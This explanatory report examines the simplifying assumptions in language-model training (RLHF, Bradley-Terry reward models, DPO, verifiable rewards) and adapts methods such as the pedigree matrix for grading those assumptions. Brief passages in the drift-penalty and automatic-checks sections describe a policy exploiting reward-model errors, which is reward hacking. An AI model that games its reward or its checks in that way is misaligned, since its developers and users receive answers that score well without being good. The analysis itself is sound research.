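# Simplifying Assumptions in AI Training: How They Are Justified and Audited

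## The training pipeline and the assumptions built into it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their behavior from training. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output does well on some measure. A training pipeline is the sequence of steps, from collecting data to updating the model, that produces a deployed AI system. Each step relies on simplifying assumptions, which are stated or implicit claims that leave out part of reality. Engineers assume, for instance, that one number can sum up how good an answer is, or that the people who rate answers know enough to rate them.

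The standard pipeline, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took shape between 2017 and 2022. Its best-known public description is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which explains how they trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions better and named the result InstructGPT. Later pipelines have more steps, but they still include most of InstructGPT's.

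The running example in this report is a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit because of scuff marks on a wall. Answer A says in three sentences that scuffs usually count as ordinary wear, that the rules vary from place to place, and that the tenant should ask for an itemized list of deductions. Answer B runs to a page, sounds like a lawyer, and states flatly that the landlord may keep nothing. A labeler, a person paid to judge answers, reads both and marks A as better.

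### From web text to usable answers

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Given the deposit question, a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with more tenants' questions, since those tend to follow on a forum page. The assumption is that existing text already contains the abilities a good assistant needs, so later steps only have to select among them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this selection with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it half the time.

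The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate their answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. This assumes that users share the contractors' idea of a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone.

### Collecting preference pairs

Writing answers is slow, and scoring them on an absolute scale is hard. In early experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Comparing answers is easier. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A labeler who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs after reading only one prompt. Each pair is recorded as a triple of the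 prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected answer $y_l$ ("losing").

Training on human labels assumes that the labeler is honest and informed, and that people choose nearly rationally, so that apart from random slips they pick the answer that better serves their aims. In the deposit case, the labeler may not know any tenancy law and cannot see which country the tenant lives in. Labelers on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but for most comparisons OpenAI paid only one labeler, "for cost reasons", so disagreement on those comparisons could not be detected from the labels.

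*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces where labelers mark how strongly they prefer one answer over another, on a scale of up to eight points. Developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which answer the labeler preferred.

### Fitting the reward model

A few tens of thousands of rankings cannot cover everything a model might write. So engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments and to give any answer a number, its reward. To get from "A beat B" to a number for each, they need a theory of how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

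$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_1)\big)}{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_1)\big)+\exp\big(r^*(x,y_2)\big)} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The function $r^*(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and the star means that nobody observes it. The symbol $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

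Suppose A's hidden score is 2 and B's is 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Elo ratings in chess also use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

The reward model's own scores are $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimizing this loss:

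$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of labeled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the label "A is better" gives a loss of 0.31. The opposite label would give a loss of 1.31, and training would raise B's score relative to A's until B's was higher.

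This step assumes that preferences come from a single score. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, break this assumption into two parts: only differences in score matter, and preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. The assumption also treats all labelers as sharing one score for each response. If tenants prefer A and landlords prefer B, the formula can only treat the split as noise.

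*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the Bradley-Terry model to modern neural networks and already adjusted it to allow for human error. Labelers compared clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Under the unmodified formula, a score difference of 10 means that a person picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries. People make mistakes more often than that, even when the choice is obvious, so the team assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%.

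### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

Now the labelers leave the room. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy (a rule that gives each possible response a probability), writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

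The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers over the training prompts. The second is the drift penalty, whose weight is set by $\beta$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge.

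Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety, keep the text coherent, and hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justifies the penalty by the danger that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty's strength depends on $\beta$. At the optimum, the odds of response A over response B equal their odds under the reference policy times $\exp\big((r_A-r_B)/\beta\big)$. With a reward difference of 1, the odds rise 2.7-fold when $\beta=1$ and 22,000-fold when $\beta=0.1$.

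The assumption at this step is that reward is monotone, meaning that the quality of the result does not go down when the reward goes up. Anyone who adds a drift penalty to guard against the reward model's errors partly concedes that this assumption fails somewhere. The penalty also protects fluency much better than it protects quality. At OpenAI, a bug once flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty while Ziegler and colleagues were asleep. When they woke, the model was writing natural-sounding text that was all sexually explicit, because their instructions had told labelers to give such content very low ratings.

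Lambert's *Training Overview* describes another, less obvious simplification. Standard RLHF treats one prompt and one answer as the whole episode, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions and consequences. The RLHF formula therefore leaves out what happens after the answer, such as whether a tenant who asked for advice gets the deposit back.

### Direct preference optimization

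Running all this means juggling several models at once, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 and which is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward term drops out, because A and B answer the same prompt and only the difference between their scores counts. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

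$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are defined as before. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. Both fractions therefore start at 1, and the loss on the deposit pair starts at 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss to 0.63.

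DPO removes the separate reward model, and with it the worry that this model will misjudge unfamiliar answers. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, as Raheja and Pochhi point out. Switching from RLHF to DPO therefore does not help a developer whose concern is that people's preferences do not fit a single score.

### Automatic checks and release

A program can check a sum, run code against tests, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but it can't check the answer to the deposit question. Training on tasks that a program can check, with the result of the check as the reward, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the term to the open Tülu 3 project of 2024. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method central to its R1 model. By 2026 several developers were training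 a set of specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then merging their skills into one model. Preference training is still used alongside this method, as in R1's final stage, which mixed automatic checks with preference reward models. Training with verifiable rewards adds a new assumption, that passing the check means the task is done.

The developer then releases the model to people who took no part in its training. This stage assumes that preferences and data are stationary, meaning they do not change over time, so what held for last year's prompts and labelers still holds. InstructGPT's training prompts came from OpenAI's early customers, most of them admitted from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Applications also collect new feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some developers use it in further training.

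### Why developers adopt these assumptions

Convenience explains most of them, but it comes in different kinds.

Some assumptions make the mathematics tractable, and Bradley-Terry is the clearest case. It uses only the difference between two scores, so the incomputable sum $Z(x)$ cancels in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation. A theory of choice that used more than score differences could leave that sum in the loss.

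Some simplifying assumptions make training data affordable. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Language data cost far more. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars. At that price, it is tempting to buy one label per pair of responses and trust it.

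Some assumptions also make the engineering simpler. Ziegler and colleagues first collected labels continuously to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changed. A bug in any part broke the whole run, and bad labelers went unnoticed until their work was already in use. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. This assumes that the policy's new answers still resemble those that labelers judged. The team's results suggest that collecting no fresh labels at all can make the policy worse on some tasks. Labelers preferred the continuously updated version's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but continuous updating made no difference on simpler style tasks.

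How an assumption can be fixed depends on the kind of convenience that motivated it. For example, a larger budget can pay for a second label but can't make a loss function computable. None of the three kinds of convenience is evidence that the assumption is true, so any grade must be based on something else.

### Written and unwritten assumptions

Some papers state these assumptions explicitly. Rafailov and colleagues write that preferences "are assumed to be generated by some latent reward model". In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) assume a human whose desires are consistent with some reward function, and immediately warn that their framework departs from reality in several ways.

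Other assumptions are habits that nobody has written down. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, call these "presumptions" and reserve "assumptions" for explicit premises. They list, among others, the presumptions that the reward remains a suitable target when users' preferences shift, and that the finished model contains no preferences except those from the collected data. The distinction is blurry. They count "more reward means better behavior" as an explicit premise because reinforcement learning as a field is built on it, but Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe the same idea as common engineering practice. As long as the reward is rising, people take the model to be improving, "which is not proven". Unwritten assumptions are probably more dangerous, if only because nobody plans to test them.

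### Where the assumptions came from

Hardly any of this was new in 2017. Lambert and colleagues trace it to fields that had little to do with one another. The idea that what people want can be measured with numbers came from philosophy and economics. It runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, which shows that if a person's choices among gambles obey certain rules of consistency, a single numerical scale can represent them. RLHF adopted the scale, but its practitioners rarely check whether people's choices obey the rules.

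Reinforcement learning took its optimization methods from control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats and autopilots. Classic control problems define success clearly, for example as using the least energy, and the mathematics that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed. Reinforcement learning combined these methods with the word "reward", from experiments on animal behavior, and with the assumption that more reward is better.

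Each premise was reasonable in the field it came from. A thermostat's target stays where it is set, and the rules of chess determine who won. Language has no such clear measure of success. Lambert and colleagues locate the main risk in the move from control problems to text with nearly unchanged optimization methods. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert adds that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, while people's preferences keep changing.

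Seven cases follow from the steps above. The last concerns a released product, where several assumptions meet.

| Case | What developers take for granted | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | One hidden number per answer explains what people prefer | Reward model, DPO |
| Monotone reward | A higher reward never means a worse result | Reinforcement learning |
| Near-rational choice | People pick what serves their aims, apart from random slips | Preference pairs |
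| Honest, informed labels | Labelers report what they think and know enough to judge | Examples and preference pairs |
| Stationarity | Preferences and data do not change over time | Every step, above all release |
| Automatic checks | Passing the check means the task is done | Training on checkable tasks |
| Two ChatGPT incidents | A reward signal has the effect its designers intended | Reinforcement learning, release |

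## How to grade the justification of an assumption

Economists have long argued about whether a theory with false assumptions needs any defense. That debate produced a useful way to sort assumptions by what a theorist claims in making them. Environmental modelers later developed a procedure for scoring assumptions one by one.

### Friedman's defense of false assumptions

Critics of standard economic theory had complained that business managers do not, and perhaps cannot, calculate which decisions would maximize their profits. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that this was irrelevant because economists should judge a theory by comparing its predictions with experience, and keep it if it fails less often than its rivals, however odd its assumptions look.

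One of Friedman's examples, which the economics website Evonomics quotes, is the hypothesis that an expert billiard player shoots as if he had measured every angle and solved the equations of motion on the spot. Nobody thinks the player actually does this, but Friedman trusted the hypothesis because a player who couldn't reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

AI developers can defend the Bradley-Terry model the same way. No labeler has a score of 2 for Answer A and 1 for Answer B stored in her head, but Friedman would accept the model if it predicts labelers' choices better than other models do. This argument at least appeals to evidence, unlike an argument from convenience. But the billiard player has years of successful shots behind him, whereas nobody checks whether the labeler who preferred Answer A was right about the deposit.

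Friedman's essay is also less clear than its reputation suggests. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds a weak thesis in it, that realism is irrelevant, and a strong one, that unrealistic assumptions are a virtue. The strong thesis can't be right as a general rule, because it would favor a theory in which businesses try to maximize their losses, which is even less realistic than perfect profit-seeking.

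Mäki also finds in the essay the more sensible view that assumptions should be good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, and that the way to check this is to test their predictions. Economists can ignore the color of a businessman's eyes but not his costs, because only leaving out the costs makes the predictions worse.

Predictions can justify an assumption only if they are about the conditions in which people will use the system. Mäki notes that some economists would test profit maximization against the behavior of individual managers, and others only against market data. Developers face a similar choice between testing a reward model on fresh labels for the kind of answers it was fitted to and testing it on the answers the policy writes after training. Success on the first test is weak evidence of success on the second, because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever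 the reward model overrates.

### What an assumption claims

In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981), Musgrave thought that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption merely simplifies the development of the theory. Musgrave argued that Friedman's dictum, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", is false of all three types.

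He also conjectured that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption and then into a mere heuristic. Auditors need to distinguish the three types to notice this retreat.

In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki revised Musgrave's scheme, using the example of assuming that an economy is closed, meaning that it has no foreign trade. This is literally false of nearly every country, but an economist who assumes it may mean that trade has a negligible effect on inflation at the accuracy central bankers need. That claim is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade. Or the economist may mean that the model applies only to countries with negligible trade. Mäki calls this an applicability assumption, a new name for Musgrave's domain assumption. Mäki also replaced the heuristic type with the early-step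 assumption, which modelers make first and relax later.

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, added the category of tractability assumptions, which modelers make because they cannot solve the problem without them. Hindriks found that relaxing such assumptions is an important source of progress in economics. Mäki objects to equating early-step assumptions with tractability assumptions, because a factor that modelers drop to make the mathematics work may turn out to be negligible, and then they have no reason to put it back.

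The most important question in grading is which of these claims can justify an assumption at all. Claims of negligibility and applicability can if they are true, because they are partly about the world. The other claims are about the people who build models. Assuming a closed economy may simplify the equations, help students, or get a paper into a certain journal (Mäki's own examples), but none of these benefits is evidence of how trade affects inflation. All three kinds of convenience in the previous section belong in this second group.

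Developers who freeze the reward model assume that the policy's answers stay close enough to the ones that labelers judged. The evidence they need depends on what they mean by "close enough".

If researchers mean that the drift has a negligible effect, they should train one policy with fresh labels and one without, and compare the results. Ziegler and colleagues did this and found that fresh labels improved summaries but not the simpler style tasks, so the claim looks false for summaries and roughly true for style.

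Developers can cite the same experiment to support the applicability claim that a frozen reward model is fine for style tasks. But they must also show that their product does only style tasks, and a chatbot that answers questions about deposits does more than that.

Developers who justify an assumption as an early step are in effect promising to collect new labels in the next round. A later version trained on those labels would show that they kept the promise, but it wouldn't help people using the current version. The tractability claim is that continuous labeling makes the pipeline too fragile to run. Ziegler's team had broken runs to support this claim, but those runs don't show how far the answers drift.

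A developer who learns that fresh labels improve summaries could drop the negligibility claim and fall back on the tractability claim without changing the documentation. The simplest way to prevent this is for the developer to write down which claim they are making before anyone looks at the evidence.

### The pedigree matrix

A training pipeline contains dozens of assumptions, too many to test each one with an experiment. Dutch environmental modelers had the same problem. In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet publicly accused his employer, the national institute for public health and the environment, of deceiving the public with poorly validated computer models, and a long debate about them followed.

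*A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) sets out a procedure for finding the weak assumptions in a long chain of calculations. A journal version, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, followed in 2011. One of the test cases was an official forecast of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone.

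The first step is to list the assumptions. The team reconstructed the ozone calculation from documents and interviews, then asked experts at a workshop to complete the list. The final list had 24 assumptions. Several came up only at the workshop, including the assumption that the global background concentration of ozone is constant.

The second step is to rank the assumptions by their influence on the result. Ideally, analysts would change each assumption and recalculate, but this can mean building a new model, so the team used expert judgment instead. Five experts each picked the seven assumptions they considered most important, and 14 of the 24 got at least one vote.

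In the third step, each expert scores each of the leading assumptions, preferably after a group discussion. The scoring grid is the pedigree matrix, where "pedigree" means how an assumption or a number came about and what supports it. It has six criteria, plus a rating of influence:

| Criterion | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of situational limitations | they hardly affected the choice | they affected the choice moderately | without them, the analyst would have assumed something totally different |
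| Plausibility | plausible | acceptable | fictive or speculative |
| Choice space | the analyst had hardly any alternatives | the analyst had a limited choice of alternatives | the analyst had plenty of alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | many peers would have assumed the same | several would have | few would have |
| Agreement among stakeholders | many stakeholders would have assumed the same | several would have | few would have |
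| Sensitivity to view and interests of the analyst | the choice hardly depends on them | the choice depends on them moderately | the choice depends on them |
| Influence on results | only local | it largely determines what its own step produces | it largely determines the indicator |

"Situational limitations" are shortages of time, money, data and the like. The "indicator" is the final number, here the deaths and admissions.

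The scores on the six criteria measure how much room an assumption left for the analyst's preferences and circumstances, not how likely it is to be true. In the remaining steps, analysts pick out the assumptions that scored low and strongly influence the results, examine why they scored low, and then replace them or rerun the calculation with alternatives. Finally, they report what they found alongside the results.

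The method has known weaknesses. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that the results may depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the session, and that the method gives no clear answer when experts disagree widely. All of these problems came up in the trials. Three experts dropped out of the ozone workshop at the last minute, leaving no one who knew some parts of the calculation well. A second group, working on the length of the growing season, followed a different ranking procedure and identified seven key assumptions instead of 14. Experts in both groups found it hard to say what stakeholders would have assumed. Kloprogge and colleagues also thought three score levels were too few and recommended five.

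Averaging the ozone scores can also hide a weak justification. One assumption was that a change in the mix of air pollutants would not alter the health risk from ozone. All five experts called it fictive or speculative, but they also thought that many of their peers would have made it, and nearly all saw hardly any alternative. Its average over the six criteria was 1.4 out of 2, which tied for the best of the 14 assumptions, even though the experts rated its influence on the result as very strong. A high average can therefore mean that a whole field shares the same guess, so popularity is a weak defense of the Bradley-Terry model.

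### Influence against strength

The pedigree matrix comes from NUSAP, a larger system that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Most scientific figures come with the first three, for example "52 kilotonnes, plus or minus 15%". NUSAP adds an expert judgment of how reliable the figure is and a pedigree score for how it was produced.

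Analysts use a diagnostic diagram to plot how strongly each input affects the result against how well it is supported. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues explain in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* why both measures are necessary. An input is a problem when it strongly affects the result and has poor support. Poor support does little harm if the input hardly affects the result, and a strong effect is acceptable if the support is good, because the remaining uncertainty then reflects the world and not the analyst's ignorance.

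The simplest case is an estimate that paint released 52 kilotonnes of solvent vapor in the Netherlands in 1998. The amount of imported paint came from good statistics and scored 0.8 for strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentage of solvent in that paint was an assumption and scored 0.3. On the diagram, it stood out as the most problematic input.

In the ozone study, the danger zone is near zero on both axes because lower scores are worse on both scales. A 0 for influence, for example, means a strong effect. The assumption of constant background ozone scored 0.6 for pedigree and 0.4 for influence, which put it in the danger zone as one of four weak links.

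The diagram can also be misleading. In a study of an energy model with about 300 variables, van der Sluijs and colleagues point out that a poorly understood factor is probably also poorly represented in the model, so its measured influence may be too low. Developers should expect the same problem in AI training. If no data exist on how labelers' ignorance of tenancy law affects the finished chatbot, an estimate that the effect is small is itself a weakly supported assumption.

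### Changing the assumption

In robustness analysis, the analyst changes an assumption and checks whether the result still holds, instead of estimating the assumption's influence. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, traces the idea to the biologist Richard Levins, who worried in 1966 that a model's results might come from its simplifications. Levins didn't think restoring all the missing detail was practical, because a fully realistic model in population biology might need 100 simultaneous equations that nobody could solve or interpret. He proposed building several models that share the assumptions about the mechanism of interest but differ in their simplifications. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

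A result that fails such a check may still be sound. Fuller draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who pointed out that Newton's law of gravity predicts the planets' movements only with the right gravitational constant. This dependence is not a defect, because independent evidence fixes the constant and it is the same everywhere. Woodward was more worried about economic models of people's concern for others, because their success depends on a few numbers that no evidence pins down and that probably vary between people and situations.

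Models of human preference in AI training look much more like Woodward's second case. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random. The true rate surely varies across labelers and tasks, so 5% or 20% would have been about as defensible. If a policy trained with 10% works well and policies trained with 5% and 20% do not, the developers have reason to distrust the result.

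Fuller argues that to tell whether a robustness check will be informative, analysts have to ask whether the assumption has several equally reasonable alternatives. The label "tractability assumption" doesn't settle this, because some tractability assumptions have none.

In epidemiology, *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions* cautions that agreement between models is not evidence for more confidence in their results. Modelers tend to make similar simplifications and may calibrate their models on the same data, so the models can all be wrong together. This goes a little far, since agreement does show that the result doesn't depend on the details that differ. But a robustness check only supports the assumptions it changes. If a developer trains one chatbot with RLHF and another with DPO on the same preference pairs, and both improve, the result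 does not depend on having a separate reward model. The agreement is not evidence for the Bradley-Terry model or the labels, because both runs used them.

### The four grades

The case sections that follow each end with one of four grades. The scale is this report's own and has no standing elsewhere.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | Someone tested the assumption in conditions of use, and it held |
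| Tolerable | The assumption is false, but someone has shown that the error is small |
| Untested | Nobody has run a test that could settle the question |
| Refuted | The assumption is false, and the effect matters |

"Conditions of use" means prompts, people and answers like those the released system will encounter. Success on a toy problem is not enough to grade an assumption "supported". Popularity and convenience don't affect the grade, so an assumption that every developer makes can still be "untested". An assumption that everybody knows is false can also be "untested" if nobody has measured the effect of the error. In that case, Mäki's question of whether the error is negligible remains open.

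Developers can show that an assumption's error is small by running an experiment, or by using a theorem that bounds the error, provided the theorem's conditions hold in practice. How small the error must be depends on the use, so the same assumption can get different grades. A grade can also go out of date as users and systems change, so monitoring has to continue after release.

Pedigree scores and diagnostic diagrams are useful for deciding what to test first. They can't be converted into grades, because an assumption can score well without any evidence that it is true, as happened with the ozone experts' scores.

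### A worked example

Suppose a developer shows labelers only the first 200 words of each answer to cut labeling costs. The developer is assuming that labelers would choose the same answer if they read both in full. In the deposit case, labelers would see all of Answer A, which is three sentences long, but they would miss the second half of Answer B, which tells the tenant to ignore any letters from the landlord's lawyer.

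The developer's reason for the cut is cost, which justifies nothing. The claim worth testing is that the cut has a negligible effect on the quality of the finished model. An auditor might score the assumption like this:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of situational limitations | 0 | With more money, labelers would read everything |
| Plausibility | 1 | A bad answer often shows early, but not always |
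| Choice space | 0 | The developer could cut later, or have labelers read a sample in full |
| Agreement among peers | 1 | Some developers would do the same |
| Agreement among stakeholders | 0 | Few tenants would accept a verdict on half an answer |
| Sensitivity to view and interests of the analyst | 1 | The developer saves money by believing it |
| Influence on results | 0 | No label reflects anything after word 200, and every later step depends on the labels |

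The six pedigree scores average 0.5, and the influence score is 0, so the assumption is deep in the danger zone. Another auditor might give different scores but would probably still put this assumption near the top of the testing list. It is currently graded as untested.

To test the assumption, the developer trains one policy on labels from shortened answers and another on labels from full answers. People who know the subjects then compare the two policies' complete answers to 1,000 recent user prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which. Before seeing the results, the developer decides that the difference matters if the policy trained on full answers wins more than 55% of the comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

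If that policy wins 51% of comparisons, the true figure is probably between 48% and 54%, and the assumption is tolerable. If it wins 64%, the assumption is refuted. If it wins 54%, the range is 51% to 57%, which includes the limit, so the assumption stays untested until the developer collects more comparisons. A grade of "supported" would require a different measurement. The developer would have to show that labelers who see shortened answers agree with labelers who see full answers as often as labelers who see full answers agree with each other.

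Even the 51% result could include a much larger difference on long answers. Suppose that nine in ten prompts get answers under 200 words, which the cut doesn't change, and that each policy wins half of those comparisons. For the overall figure to be 51%, the policy trained on full answers would have to win 60% of the comparisons on long answers, which is well over the limit. But only 100 of the 1,000 prompts would have long answers, and the margin of error on 100 comparisons is about 10 points. The assumption would be tolerable for the product as a whole, but there would be too few long answers to tell whether it is tolerable for them.

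## The assumption that preferences come from a single score

The Bradley-Terry model underlies both reward models and DPO, so its failures affect almost every pipeline that learns from preferences. Applying it to chatbot answers involves four assumptions. The first is that each answer to a prompt has one score. The second is that preferences never run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The third is that the chance of a labeler picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, through one particular S-shaped curve. The fourth is that all labelers share the same scores, so they disagree only by chance.

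*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what this implies about labelers. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each labeler adds a personal error to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two errors must follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, and the distribution must be the same for every prompt and pair. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is a rival model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

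Assuming a single score gives developers a very compact model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that $n$ answers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, while Bradley-Terry has only $n-1$ free parameters. The nine answers that an InstructGPT labeler might rank have 36 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only 8 free parameters. The other 28 probabilities follow from the assumption, so any of them could be wrong.

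### More than the absence of cycles

A third answer to the deposit question, C, only tells the tenant to hire a lawyer. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. If we assumed just that majority preferences contain no cycles, we could conclude only that more than half prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share would be about 84%.

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, equal the difference between the two scores. If 70% of labelers prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each difference is 0.847. Score differences add up, so A must lead C by 1.695, which means 84.5% of labelers should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the log-odds are 0.405, which is 1.29 lower than the scores require. The majority preferences still give a consistent ranking of A, B, C, but no set of scores can produce these three percentages.

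Between the two requirements lies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Bradley-Terry implies this condition but demands more:

| Labelers who prefer A to C | Free of cycles | Strong stochastic transitivity | Gap from Bradley-Terry, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
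| 45% | no | no | 1.90 |
| 60% | yes | no | 1.29 |
| 75% | yes | yes | 0.60 |
| 84.5% | yes | yes | 0 |

The same test works for any number of answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a single score per answer can reproduce a set of preference probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.405 = 1.29.

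Ordinary preference data rarely allow this test. It needs many labels on each of three pairs that form a loop, but Sun and colleagues note that developers typically compare each response only once, so there are no loops to check. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, but a ranking can't contain a loop. Most violations of the assumption therefore don't show up in data collected in the standard ways.

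### Cycles in real comparisons

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two chatbots' answers, has enough votes to test the assumption. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 language models, dropped the ties and kept the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Some of that is bound to be noise, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

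The violation is probably real but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best single-score model loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The loss was largest for coding prompts. But these figures are for whole chatbots, and a chatbot's average over many prompts may fit a single score much better than the individual answers that a reward model has to score. The votes also come from many people and prompts, and pooling them can itself create cycles.

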